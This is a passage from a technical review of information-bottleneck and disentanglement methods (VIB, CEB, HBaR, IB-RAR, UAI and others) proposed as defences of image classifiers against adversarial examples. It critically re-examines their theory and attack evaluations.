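The noise limits how much information the code carries about the image. If the means of two images' codes differ by much less than the noise, the codes are nearly indistinguishable. Gradients can still flow back to $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ because the formula keeps the random part $\epsilon_k$ separate. A single linear layer followed by a softmax turns the code into class probabilities $q(y|z)$.

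The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log q(y|z) + \beta \log \frac{p(z|x)}{q(z)}\Big],$$

averaged over images, labels and noise. The first term is the usual cross-entropy, computed on the noisy code. It is an upper bound on $H(Y|Z)$, because a classifier with imperfect probabilities pays more than the true remaining uncertainty.

The second term compares $p(z|x)$, the distribution of codes for this image, with a fixed reference $q(z)$, usually a standard normal distribution. For each image its average is

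$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \big(\mu_k^2 + \sigma_k^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_k^2\big).$$

This penalty is zero only if the encoder outputs a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so an encoder with zero penalty on every image outputs pure noise. The strength parameter $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalizes more informative outputs.

The penalty is an upper bound on $I(Z;X)$, and the bound can be loose. Suppose one coordinate of the code has a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 2 for half the images and $-2$ for the other half. The coordinate can reveal at most one bit, which is the half the image belongs to, but the penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 2^2 = 2$ nats, or about 2.9 bits. The penalty is the same even if the two halves are the two classes and the coordinate encodes only the label.

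### The conditional version

Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, proposed charging only for information that the label does not account for. Since the code depends on the image alone, the chain rule gives

$$I(Z;X) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X|Y).$$

The last term is the information the code still carries about the image once the label is known. The conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) penalises only this term, maximising $I(Z;Y) - e^{-\rho} I(Z;X|Y)$. A lower $\rho$ means stronger compression. The penalty's weight, $e^{-\rho}$, is 1 at $\rho = 0$ and about 0.05 at $\rho = 3$, and it approaches zero as $\rho$ grows.

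In theory this changes nothing. Substituting the chain rule turns the CEB objective into the ordinary bottleneck with $\beta = 1/(1+e^{\rho})$, so the two have the same ideal solutions. In practice the bound is tighter. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, replace VIB's single reference distribution with one for each class:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log q(y|z) + e^{-\rho} \log \frac{p(z|x)}{q(z|y)}\Big].$$

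They fix the standard deviation of the noise at 1 and learn a centre $\mu_y$ for each class. If $f(x)$ is the encoder's output before the noise, the average penalty for an image becomes

$$\frac{e^{-\rho}}{2}\,\|f(x) - \mu_y\|^2.$$

Training a CEB classifier therefore means adding noise to the last layer before the class scores and pulling each image's code towards the centre of its class. In the earlier example, where the two classes have means of 2 and $-2$, the CEB penalty would be zero. Fischer and Alemi remove the noise at test time, so an attacker does not have to average over it.

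Fischer's intuition, offered as a hypothesis to test, is that a compressed code should resist attack because it scales each feature according to its importance for predicting the label. An attacker who wants to exploit a fragile feature would then have to change it much more. This works if fragile features are also poor predictors, but in the example from Tsipras and colleagues they are the best predictors available, so a bottleneck keeps them over other features. The CEB penalty also doesn't force the encoder to be smooth.

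### The CIFAR-10 study

Fischer and Alemi trained 25 CEB networks on CIFAR-10, with $\rho$ ranging from $-1$ to 5 in steps of 0.25. Each was a Wide ResNet, a large convolutional network, trained for 1,500 passes through the data on randomly distorted images, without adversarial examples. The eight networks with $\rho$ below 1 did no better than guessing, which Fischer and Alemi attribute to the networks being too small for such strong compression.

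The rest had between 93.9% and 95.1% accuracy on clean images, about the same as the 94.4% of an ordinary network and well above the 87.3% of the adversarially trained model from Mądry and colleagues. Under a 20-step PGD attack with an $\ell_2$ limit, CEB networks kept over 80% accuracy, compared with 45.7% for the adversarially trained model. Many CEB networks also beat that model under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the kind it had trained on. Robustness generally rose as $\rho$ fell, as one would expect if compression were responsible.

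Fischer and Alemi's result depended heavily on leaving out batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales a network's activations using averages over a batch of images. When they kept it, CEB networks of the same design rarely scored above 10% under the $\ell_\infty$ attack. So compression alone did not produce the result, and the theory behind CEB does not explain why batch normalisation should cancel the benefit.

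The ordinary network's score is also odd. It had no defence and kept only 8% accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, yet it kept 66% under the $\ell_2$ attack, 20 points more than the adversarially trained model. An attack that fools a robust model on more than half of the images should leave an undefended model with almost no accuracy. When Ilyas and colleagues ran $\ell_2$ attacks on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network lost all its accuracy and the adversarially trained one kept most of it, although it had trained on $\ell_2$ attacks. Fischer and Alemi concluded that adversarial training had failed to generalise to an unfamiliar attack, but the attack itself is at least as likely an explanation.

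The step size may have contributed. Fischer and Alemi used 20 steps, each $\tfrac{1}{15}$ of the limit. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, these steps can move a pixel by a total of at most $\tfrac{4}{3}$ of the limit, but crossing the full allowed range takes twice the limit. An attack that starts in a bad direction therefore has little room to correct its course.

### Corrupted photographs

The same paper also tests networks on ImageNet-C, where the results do not depend on an attacker finding the right direction. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, frost and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet test photographs at five strengths each. Fischer and Alemi trained 86 ImageNet networks of different depths and widths, with and without AutoAugment, which randomly distorts training images. For each design, they compared one ordinary network with ten CEB networks and picked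 the CEB network with the best accuracy on clean test images.

For a ResNet-50 trained without AutoAugment, CEB lowered the error on clean photographs from 24.0% to 22.8%. The error fell from 71.3% to 65.4% on images with Gaussian noise, and from 68.3% to 65.3% on images with frost. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that expose common weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers, it fell from 96.8% to 94.9%. The CEB network was the best of ten on clean images, which gives it a small advantage in clean accuracy but seems unlikely to explain a six-point gain on noisy images. AutoAugment on its own had a larger effect, lowering the error on Gaussian noise from 71.3% to 59.8%.

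The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10. On its corrupted test images, a CEB network with $\rho = 0$ had a mean corruption error of 52.0, compared with 61.2 for one with $\rho = 5$. This measure divides a network's errors by those of a fixed baseline, so lower is better. Both networks had the advantage of training with changes in brightness and contrast, which are also among the test corruptions. Fischer and Alemi do not explain how they trained a network at $\rho = 0$ when every network below $\rho = 1$ in the main study had failed.

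They also attacked the ImageNet networks, using targeted PGD with perturbations limited to 16/255. Most ResNet-50 networks had accuracy below 1%, with or without CEB. For the deeper ResNet-152, CEB raised accuracy from 0.09% to 17.09%, and a version twice as wide reached almost 20%. Unlike the corruption results, these figures depend on how well the attack worked.

### The re-evaluation

A year later, Korshunova and colleagues tested both methods for gradient masking. Alemi, who had helped develop VIB and CEB, was one of the five authors.

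They first trained ten VIB networks on MNIST for each value of $\beta$, each from a different random starting point. Against FGSM, the networks did much better than ordinary ones, as Alemi and colleagues had reported. But the networks also kept well over 10% accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.5, which no classifier can do against a working attack, so FGSM must have been relying on misleading gradients.

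Korshunova and colleagues then ran PGD with 40 steps and a perturbation limit of 0.2. Accuracy fell each time they added restarts, until it reached zero. At a limit of 0.1, with enough restarts, the VIB networks were less robust than the ordinary baseline.

They trained CEB networks with a ResNet-18 encoder on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD and a single restart. Some of their ordinary networks, which had no defence, scored higher than the 45.8% reported for the adversarially trained model, and so passed the kind of test that had made CEB look better than adversarial training. More restarts again lowered the CEB scores sharply.

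For a better estimate they combined three attacks at a limit of 8/255:

- the PGD variant from AutoAttack with the cross-entropy loss, using 100 steps and five restarts;
- the same attack with the logit-based loss;
- an attack called MultiTargeted, which aims at the different wrong classes, using 200 steps and ten restarts.

Under attack, the undefended networks' accuracy fell to zero. The CEB networks' accuracy varied widely with the random seed that set their starting weights, and the best reached 15.8%. All of them still had over 90% accuracy on clean images, apart from runs that failed to train, which Korshunova and colleagues left out.

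Plots of the loss around individual test images help explain the difference between the attacks. For the best CEB network, the cross-entropy loss was flat over much of the region the attacker could search, so gradient-based attacks had little gradient to follow. Adversarially trained networks instead have smooth, sloping loss surfaces.

Korshunova and colleagues tested smaller networks with a different design from those in the original study, but they reproduced the apparent robustness with a similar attack, found it in undefended networks as well, and removed most of it with better attacks. The original PGD figures of over 80% are therefore poor evidence of resistance. To establish resistance, someone would have to run a stronger set of attacks on the original networks.

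### A test with two features

Gradient masking makes it hard to see what a bottleneck network has learned from photographs, so Korshunova and colleagues also used a problem with only two inputs. The first, $x_1$, is uniform between 0 and 10 for one class and between $-10$ and 0 for the other, so its sign always gives the label. The second, $x_2$, lies between $-1$ and 1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time.

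An ideal bottleneck should ignore $x_2$. The sign of $x_1$ carries one bit of information about the label, the sign of $x_2$ carries about 0.53 bits, and recording either sign takes the same number of bits. Unlike in the example from Tsipras and colleagues, the robust feature here is also the better predictor, so compression favors robustness.

The trained VIB network nevertheless relied partly on $x_2$. Shifting $x_2$ alone by 1 against the label lowered its accuracy. Korshunova and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including the training algorithm, the approximate loss and the conflict between the loss's two terms, but do not choose between them. Encoder noise could be another cause, because it can hide the sign of $x_1$ when $x_1$ is close to zero, and $x_2$ then provides useful extra evidence.

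Korshunova and colleagues called their results inconclusive on whether bottleneck models are more robust than undefended ones. The VIB gains on MNIST disappeared. Some CEB networks on CIFAR-10 were clearly better than the baseline under the strongest attack, but others trained in the same way were not, and nobody could explain why. Part of the variation may reflect how well the attack worked on each network. A dependable method would need to reach the better result from any starting point.

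### The HSIC bottleneck

VIB and CEB both rely on noise and approximate distributions. *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Jian et al., 2021) avoids both by replacing mutual information with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can be computed directly from a batch of images.

The calculation starts with a table $K_X$ of how similar each pair of images in the batch is, and a second table $K_Z$ of how similar their representations are. A Gaussian kernel measures the similarity, giving 1 for identical items and close to 0 for very different ones. After subtracting row and column averages, one multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the results:

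$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}(X,Z) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K_X H K_Z H),$$

where $n$ is the number of images and $H$ is the matrix that subtracts the averages. The total is large if similar images tend to have similar representations and close to zero if the two kinds of similarity are unrelated.

The method, called HBaR, adds two penalties to the ordinary loss $\mathcal{L}$ at each of the network's $M$ layers:

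$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda_x \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z_j) - \lambda_y \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Z_j).$$

The $\lambda_x$ term makes each layer depend less on the image, and the $\lambda_y$ term makes it depend more on the label. Both are necessary. When Wang and colleagues removed the $\lambda_y$ term on CIFAR-10, the network discarded everything and its accuracy fell to 10%.

### What the HSIC theorems establish

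Wang and colleagues support the method with two theorems about a two-class network with a single output $h(x)$. The network computes a representation $Z = f(X)$, then the output $g(Z)$. Both theorems assume that $h$ and $g$ are continuous and bounded, and that the kernels are universal, meaning that combinations of them can approximate any such function to any desired accuracy.

Theorem 1 bounds the variance of the output:

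$$\mathrm{Var}(h(X)) \le C \cdot \mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z),$$

where $C$ depends on the sizes of the functions involved. The argument is short. HSIC is at least as large as the covariance between suitable functions of $X$ and of $Z$. Choosing $h(X)$ and $g(Z)$, which are the same quantity, turns the covariance into a variance.

This variance measures how much the output differs between images, not how much an attack can change it. A useful classifier needs a large variance. If it outputs $+1$ for half the images and $-1$ for the other half, the variance is 1. Forcing the variance towards zero would make the classifier give every image the same answer.

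The proof also has a gap, as a simple example shows. Let $X$ be a single normally distributed number, and let the representation and output both be $\sin(kX)$. As $k$ grows, the output swings faster and its variance stays close to one half. But a Gaussian kernel of fixed width averages out these rapid swings, so HSIC tends to zero and the inequality fails. A universal kernel can approximate a rapidly changing function, but only with functions that have a very large norm in the kernel's own space, and HSIC does not bound the covariance of those functions. This gap matters because attackers exploit functions that change rapidly.

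Theorem 2 is about attacks. It assumes that every pixel is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then for every change $\delta$ of at most $r$ per pixel,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[|h(X+\delta) - h(X)|\big] \le \frac{r\,d\,\sqrt{-2\log o(1)}}{\sigma}\,C'\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z) + o(r).$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixel values, $C'$ is another constant, $o(1)$ is any quantity that goes to zero as $r$ does, and $o(r)$ is any quantity that goes to zero faster than $r$.

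The change $\delta$ in this statement cannot depend on the image because it stands outside the average, so the theorem covers an attacker who adds one fixed pattern to every image. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack compute a new pattern for each image, and the same paper's definition of robustness allows this by placing the maximum over $\delta$ inside the average. Choosing a pattern for each image can make an attack much stronger. Suppose each image is vulnerable to only one of a thousand patterns, and that pattern varies between images. A fixed pattern would then fool about one image in a thousand, while an attacker who chose a pattern for each image could fool them all.

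The last steps of the proof would work even for patterns that depend on the image, because they bound each output change by the slopes at that image. But an earlier step fails. Stein's identity relates the covariance between a pixel and the output to the average slope of the output, in which positive and negative slopes cancel. The proof then replaces the absolute value of this average with the average of the absolute slopes, which can be far larger. For $\sin(10X)$ with $\sigma = 1$, the average slope is about $2 \times 10^{-21}$ and the average absolute slope is about 6.4. Without that step, the argument can at most limit how far a fixed pattern shifts the average output, and individual outputs could still change by large amounts in opposite directions while the average barely moves.

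Even if the inequality held, it would be of little use for judging any particular network. The factor $\sqrt{-2\log o(1)}$ grows without limit as $r$ shrinks, so the bound on the change per unit of $r$ grows too, unless HSIC is exactly zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real images are not normally distributed and say they would like a more general theorem, so for now the evidence for HBaR is experimental.

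### HBaR under attack

Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with HBaR and no attacked images. It scored 34.85% under 20-step PGD at a limit of 8/255, compared with 8.57% for ordinary training. Both models scored about 95% on clean images. They also varied $\lambda_x$ while keeping $\lambda_y$ at 0.05. The HSIC values here are for the last hidden layer, and accuracies are in percent.

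| $\lambda_x$ | HSIC with image | HSIC with label | No attack | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.45 | 4.76 | 95.32 | 8.57 |
| 0.004 | 30.12 | 8.77 | 95.45 | 5.23 |
| 0.005 | 11.56 | 8.45 | 95.44 | 23.73 |
| 0.006 | 6.07 | 8.30 | 95.35 | 34.85 |
| 0.007 | 4.81 | 8.24 | 95.13 | 15.80 |
| 0.008 | 4.44 | 8.21 | 95.13 | 8.43 |
| 0.010 | 4.09 | 7.87 | 92.33 | 2.90 |

Accuracy under attack peaks at 0.006 and falls by more than half at 0.007, while both HSIC values barely change. If lower dependence on the image made networks robust, accuracy should keep rising down the table. The ordinary network also depends on the image least of all, yet it is much less robust than the best HBaR network. Wang and colleagues reply that dependence on the label matters too, and the ordinary network does have a low value there. But the label value falls only from 8.30 to 8.24 between 0.006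 and 0.007, which does not explain the drop in accuracy. The attack may have worked better on some of these networks than on others.

The 8.57% for ordinary training is another reason for caution, since the undefended networks of Korshunova and colleagues scored zero under a stronger set of attacks at the same limit. On MNIST, at a limit of 0.3, the best HBaR network trained without attacked images scored 8.33% under PGD. This was better than the zero for ordinary training, but below the roughly 10% that a classifier would score by giving every digit the same label.

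AutoAttack is a better test than PGD, and Wang and colleagues ran it on the CIFAR-10 network at a range of limits. HBaR did better in almost all cases than the other bottleneck methods, including VIB and an earlier HSIC method that trains a network one layer at a time. However, the paper shows these results only as curves and gives no number for the usual limit of 8/255. The reported 34.85% comes from PGD alone, so it is an upper bound that AutoAttack might lower considerably. Wang and colleagues describe the gain when training without attacked images as modest.

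### Choosing layers and removing channels

*IB-RAR* (Xu, Perin and Picek, 2023) starts from the same loss as HBaR, with HSIC in place of mutual information, but applies the penalties only to certain layers. It also switches off the 5% of channels in the last convolutional layer that depend least on the label.

To choose which layers to penalize, Xu and colleagues trained a separate network with the penalties at each part of VGG16, an older convolutional design, and measured its accuracy under PGD. Penalties in the first four convolutional blocks had no effect, and the best single layer gave 9.85%. Penalizing the last convolutional block and the first two fully connected layers, and removing the weak channels, gave 35.86%, compared with 25.61% for penalizing all layers. Xu and colleagues stress that the network reached this score without prior knowledge of adversarial examples. Its training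 images included none, but they used PGD results to choose the layers and then reported accuracy under the same attack.

To their credit, they also tried an adaptive attack, which runs PGD on the full training loss, including the HSIC terms, instead of on the cross-entropy alone. These are the results, in percent, for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255.

| Attack | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
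| PGD on the cross-entropy | 35.86 | 31.37 |
| PGD on the full training loss | 15.38 | 22.64 |

The adaptive attack more than halved the reported accuracy, so the network's robust accuracy is at most 15.38%. Running the attack for ten times as many steps raised accuracy. More steps should not weaken a working attack, so this one was probably not finding the worst changes to the images. Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the method withstands adaptive attacks, because a network with ordinary training scores almost zero. They did not use AutoAttack.

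The gain also depends heavily on the type of network. With a ResNet-18, the same method reached only 5.37% accuracy under ordinary 10-step PGD, compared with zero for standard training. Removing weak channels had little effect on the ResNet-18 but raised VGG16's accuracy from 12.39% to 35.86%. Xu and colleagues accept that no bottleneck method, including theirs, matches strong adversarial training on its own.

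### Newer work

The face-recognition study by Torp and colleagues used AutoAttack, and none of their networks withstood it at the usual perturbation limit. Their HSIC measurements also show that adding a compression term to the loss does not guarantee a compressed network. At its usual settings, the BiDO defence left HSIC at about 73.7 in all four measured layers, slightly above the 71.7 to 72.7 of an undefended network. After they changed the weight of the penalty, HSIC fell to between 1.3 and 9.3 in three of the layers but stayed at 71.8 in the fourth.

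Torp and colleagues also found that the better a defence protected the training photographs, the more vulnerable the network was to adversarial examples. A linear fit between the two had an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. They argue that these defences work by pushing networks towards fragile features. A correlation across a few defences cannot prove this, but one would expect the opposite correlation if such penalties removed fragile features first.

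In *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck*, Zha, Fan and colleagues (2026) apply the idea behind CEB to spiking neural networks, which pass signals between units as brief pulses and can run on low-power chips. They penalise the information about the image that remains once the label is known, and learn a separate reference distribution for each class. They argue that VIB's single reference pulls all classes towards the same point and makes them harder to separate.

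On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), they report higher accuracy under attack without adversarial training, but only claim this for the attacks they evaluated. The choice of attack is especially important for these networks because each unit either fires or does not, so its output has no useful derivative. Gradient-based attacks therefore have to use a smooth approximation. If the approximation gives misleading gradients, the network will look robust for the same reason that the early VIB networks did. An attack that uses no gradients, such as Square Attack, would help show whether the gain is real or an artefact of the approximation.

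## Does separating class factors from nuisance factors work better?

A bottleneck network has to learn which information to drop without explicit guidance. Jaiswal, Brekelmans and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discovery and Separation of Features for Invariant Representation Learning* that this is hard in practice, because compression removes nuisance information alone only if the encoder can already separate it from class information. A split representation makes this separation an explicit part of training. One part of the code predicts the label, and another holds whatever else is needed to reconstruct the image. At test time, the classifier uses only the first part.

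### Two codes competing for information

Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance*, introduced a method of this kind, known as UAI. Its encoder turns an image $x$ into two codes, $e_1$ and $e_2$, and several other networks train alongside it:

- A predictor guesses the label $y$ from $e_1$.
- A decoder rebuilds the image from $e_2$ and a noisy copy of $e_1$, in which dropout has set random entries to zero.
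- Two "disentanglers" try to predict $e_2$ from $e_1$ and $e_1$ from $e_2$, while the encoder learns to make both fail.

The training loss is a weighted sum,

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{pred}}(y, e_1) + \beta L_{\text{dec}}(x, \tilde e_1, e_2) + \gamma L_{\text{dis}}(e_1, e_2),$$

where $\tilde e_1$ is the noisy copy and $L_{\text{dis}}$ penalises overlap between the codes.

The noise discourages the encoder from storing everything in $e_1$. To redraw a slanted 7, for example, the decoder needs the slant. Dropout will often erase the slant if it is stored in $e_1$, so $e_2$ is the safer place. Without the noise, the predictor and decoder could both do well even if $e_1$ held the entire image and $e_2$ held nothing.

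Too much weight on reconstruction would pull class information into $e_2$ as well. Jaiswal and colleagues therefore recommend starting with $\alpha$ far above $\beta$ and raising $\beta$ as long as prediction improves. They used $\alpha = 100$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$ on every dataset, and updated the disentanglers five times for each update of the other networks.

UAI needs no labels for the nuisance factors, unlike most earlier methods. Controllable Adversarial Invariance (CAI), which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2017, is a form of adversarial invariance learning that reverses the second network's gradient before it reaches the encoder. The variational fair autoencoder (VFAE) receives the nuisance label separately, as the decoder of Moyer and colleagues does. It also penalises differences between the codes of different nuisance groups.

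On photographs of 38 people under five kinds of lighting, UAI identified the person 95% of the time, compared with 89% for CAI and 85% for VFAE. A classifier trained to predict the lighting from UAI's $e_1$ was right 24% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. With the representations from CAI and VFAE, the figure was 57% for both, even though those methods had used lighting labels.

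Nuisance labels can also fit a method too narrowly to the labelled factor. Jaiswal and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits rotated by up to 45 degrees, then tested them on digits with thickened or thinned strokes. CAI used the rotation angle as its nuisance label. On the thickest digits, it scored 51.9%, compared with 53.4% for a plain network and 60.6% for UAI.

### What the split leaves in the predictive part

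The 2018 paper reports no tests against adversarial attacks, and there is reason to doubt that its method would withstand them. UAI sorts information by whether it helps to predict the label. The fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in CIFAR-10 do help, so the predictor's loss favours encoding them in $e_1$ along with the object's shape. *Unified Adversarial Invariance* (Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges a similar limit for social biases, since methods without nuisance labels cannot remove a factor that correlates with the target. The extended method therefore adds a network like CAI's for labelled factors, but nobody can label every fragile pattern.

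Removing information about an ordinary nuisance, such as rotation, from the code does not make a network robust to every change in that nuisance. *Discovery and Separation of Features* limits the information in the predictive code, $e_1$, and uses HSIC, the dependence measure behind HBaR, to reduce dependence between the two codes. On rotated digits, this lowered the accuracy of predicting the angle from $e_1$ to 20.0%, which is chance for five angles, compared with 33.8% for UAI. Digit classification accuracy still fell from 98.1% at the training angles to 87.3% at 55 degrees and 73.2% at 65 degrees.

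The code contained no detectable information about the five training angles, yet a slightly larger rotation still changed many answers. The same problem weakened the theoretical case for bottlenecks, because removing information on average does not guarantee how a classifier will behave on unfamiliar images. An adversarial pattern is usually much less like the training data than a rotation by another 20 degrees.

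### Three parts and swapped codes

Zhu, Xie and Abd-Almageed (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Invariant Representation Learning Via Disentangling Known and Unknown Nuisance Factors*, claimed to improve robustness to adversarial attack without adversarial training. Their network splits its representation of an image into three parts: $z_p$ for predicting the class, $z_{nk}$ for known nuisances such as ink colour, and $z_{nu}$ for unknown ones such as handwriting style. The encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate, as in VIB, and a decoder reconstructs the image.

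To find the known nuisances, the network trains on pairs of images that differ in exactly $k$ underlying factors. It is given $k$ but not which factors changed. Training on a pair takes four steps.

1. Encode both images and measure how far apart the two distributions are for each nuisance coordinate, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If both standard deviations are 1 and the means are 0 and 2, for instance, the divergence is 2 nats.
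2. Treat the $k$ coordinates with the largest divergence as those that record the changed factors.
3. Swap all the other nuisance coordinates between the two images, and swap the predictive parts too.
4. Decode the new codes and penalise any difference from the original reconstructions.

If the two images differ only in ink colour and one coordinate records ink colour, the swapped coordinates already match, so the reconstructions should not change. If colour is spread over several coordinates, the swap moves some of it to the other image and the penalty rises. Swapping $z_p$ leaves the reconstructions unchanged only if both images show the same class.

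The swaps are error-prone early in training, when the coordinates mean little. So Zhu and colleagues start by swapping one coordinate in pairs that differ in one factor, then gradually increase both numbers. On a dataset of simple rendered shapes, this schedule raised one standard measure of separation from 0.492 to 0.716, out of a perfect 1.

A second penalty separates the class from the unknown nuisances. For each class in a batch, the method averages the means and variances of $z_p$, draws a new predictive code from the averaged distribution, and decodes it together with an image's own nuisance code. The result should match the image's original reconstruction. If $z_p$ had stored the slant of one 7, averaging over all the 7s would blur the slant and make the reconstruction worse, so the model has to store the slant in the nuisance code instead.

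Zhu and colleagues consider this step necessary because independence alone does not guarantee a correct split. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent standard normal variables, with $a$ describing the class and $b$ the slant. Then $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$ are also independent and standard normal, but each mixes class with slant. Their conclusion that earlier methods, including UAI, cannot rule out such mixtures goes too far, because UAI also trains on labels, and $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ predicts the class less well than $a$ does. Labels do not rule out every mixture, though, so the extra constraint could still help.

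Finally, a contrastive loss gathers the predictive codes of each class together. Let $s_{ij} = e^{z_i \cdot z_j/\tau}$ be the similarity between the predictive codes of images $i$ and $j$, where $\tau$ sets how sharply it distinguishes near codes from far ones. The loss for image $i$ is the average of

$$\log \frac{\sum_{k \ne i} s_{ik}}{s_{ij}}$$

over the other images $j$ of its class in the batch, while the sum runs over every other image in the batch. The loss falls when $z_i$ is more similar to codes of its own class than to the rest of the batch. Training everything together gave unreliable results, so Zhu and colleagues trained the final classifier separately on the cross-entropy.

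### New colours and new angles

The main tests measured accuracy when a known nuisance took values absent from training. In one, coloured MNIST digits appeared on three new background colours. The other two used rendered shapes (3dShapes) and photographs of real objects on a robot arm (MPI3D), with the objects in new colours. NN+DIM is a method by Sanchez and colleagues that also trains on pairs of images. "Worst" is the accuracy on the worst-performing group of test images, and all figures are percentages.

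| Method | Digits, average | Digits, worst | 3dShapes, average | 3dShapes, worst | MPI3D, average | MPI3D, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 95.12 | 66.17 | 98.87 | 96.89 | 90.12 | 87.89 |
| VFAE | 93.12 | 65.54 | 97.72 | 93.34 | 86.69 | 82.43 |
| CAI | 93.56 | 63.17 | 97.62 | 94.32 | 86.63 | 82.16 |
| Moyer and colleagues | 93.31 | 70.12 | 97.11 | 94.46 | 87.04 | 85.61 |
| UAI | 94.74 | 74.25 | 97.13 | 95.21 | 87.89 | 83.01 |
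| NN+DIM | 94.48 | 80.25 | 97.03 | 96.02 | 88.81 | 82.01 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 97.96 | 90.43 | 98.52 | 97.63 | 91.32 | 89.17 |

The one large gain is in worst-case accuracy on digits, which rises from 66.2% to 90.4%. On the other two datasets, the new method and the plain network are within two points. All five older invariance methods, though designed to ignore nuisance changes, had lower average accuracy than the plain network on all three datasets.

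Rotation served as an unknown nuisance. The networks were trained on coloured digits rotated by up to 45 degrees and tested on digits rotated by 65 and 75 degrees in both directions. At +65 degrees, average accuracy rose only from 85.8% to 87.3%, but worst-case accuracy rose from 65.8% to 82.3%. At +75 degrees, average accuracy rose from 68.3% to 73.2% and worst-case accuracy from 49.9% to 63.3%.

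### The Carlini–Wagner results

Zhu and colleagues call robustness to attack a secondary objective. They ran FGSM and PGD but present those results only in a figure. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, they give a table of the percentage of test images still classified correctly, where $c$ is the weight on fooling the network relative to keeping the change small.

| Method | Coloured digits, $c=0.01$ | Coloured digits, $c=0.1$ | Coloured digits, $c=1$ | CIFAR-10, $c=0.01$ | CIFAR-10, second setting | CIFAR-100, $c=0.01$ |
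|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 92.3 | 61.6 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 11.2 | 10.3 |
| UAI | 91.6 | 60.7 | 27.9 | 31.0 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| CAI | 90.2 | 59.4 | 26.7 | 31.9 | 10.5 | 8.1 |
| NN+DIM | 91.7 | 63.8 | 29.5 | 29.6 | 13.5 | 12.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 94.5 | 79.2 | 49.6 | 46.2 | 20.4 | 21.3 |

The new method scores highest in every column, often by a wide margin, but UAI and CAI score below the plain network in five of the six columns. If separating nuisance factors from class factors were enough to make a network robust, UAI should have shown some of the benefit.

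These figures are not robust accuracies, because a value of $c$ is not a limit on the size of the change. Suppose the true class leads its rival by $g$ in the logits, and a change of length $r$ in the best direction cuts the lead to $g - sr$. The attack minimises

$$r^2 + c\,(g - sr)$$

until the lead disappears. The minimum is at $r = cs/2$, while the decision boundary is at $r = g/s$, so the attack reaches the boundary only if $c \ge 2g/s^2$. With a lead of 4 and a slope of 20, the boundary is at a distance of 0.2 and the attack needs $c$ to be at least 0.02. At $c = 0.01$ it stops halfway there, and the image counts as correctly classified.

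The result also depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing all of a network's logits by ten does not change its answers, but it affects this attack in the same way as dividing $c$ by ten. With its logits divided by ten, the plain network in the table would score 61.6% on coloured digits at $c = 1$ instead of 28.2%, well above the new method's 49.6%. Zhu and colleagues do not report the scale of the logits, and training the classifier separately could easily have altered it.

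Carlini and Wagner avoided this problem by searching for a suitable $c$ for each image, and their attack succeeded on every image they tried with an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Here the plain network kept 30.1% accuracy. Zhu and colleagues describe $c$ as an initial value, so they may have searched too, but accuracy falls so steeply as $c$ rises that any search must have been short.

If the gain is real, it's also unclear which component causes it, because nobody attacked the different versions of the training scheme. Zhu and colleagues compared them only on how well the factors separated and how accurate the network was on new colours and angles. On digits turned by 65 degrees, cross-entropy alone gave a worst-case accuracy of 65.3%. Adding the contrastive loss raised it to 67.8%, and training the classifier separately raised it to 82.3%, so the training schedule matters a great deal for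 new angles.

The contrastive loss is a plausible source of the robustness. Like the CEB penalty, it gathers each class into a tight cluster, and it might leave wider margins between classes. Robustness gained this way would have little to do with removing nuisance factors. The swapping step is a less likely explanation on CIFAR-10, which has no labels for factors such as background or pose. Zhu and colleagues do not explain how they found CIFAR-10 image pairs that differ in a known number of factors.

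The paper does not report two experiments that a convincing test would include. One would remove the swapping, the class-averaged reconstruction and the contrastive loss one at a time, and run AutoAttack on each version. The other would use an adaptive attack that targets the predictive code directly, for example by pushing $z_p$ towards the average code of another class.

### Noise as an instrument

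In *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022) tested their method, CausalIB, with AutoAttack. CausalIB builds on VIB and tries to separate an image's content from its style, which they consider the fragile part. It uses an instrumental variable, a tool from statistics. This is a variable that affects the cause under study but is unrelated to the hidden factors that influence both cause and effect.

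Their instrument is random noise $r$ added to a feature $x$ inside the network. In a simple linear model, the output is $y = w_{xy}x + w_{sy}s$, where $s$ is the unseen style. Two noise samples shift the feature while the style stays the same, so subtracting the outputs removes the style term:

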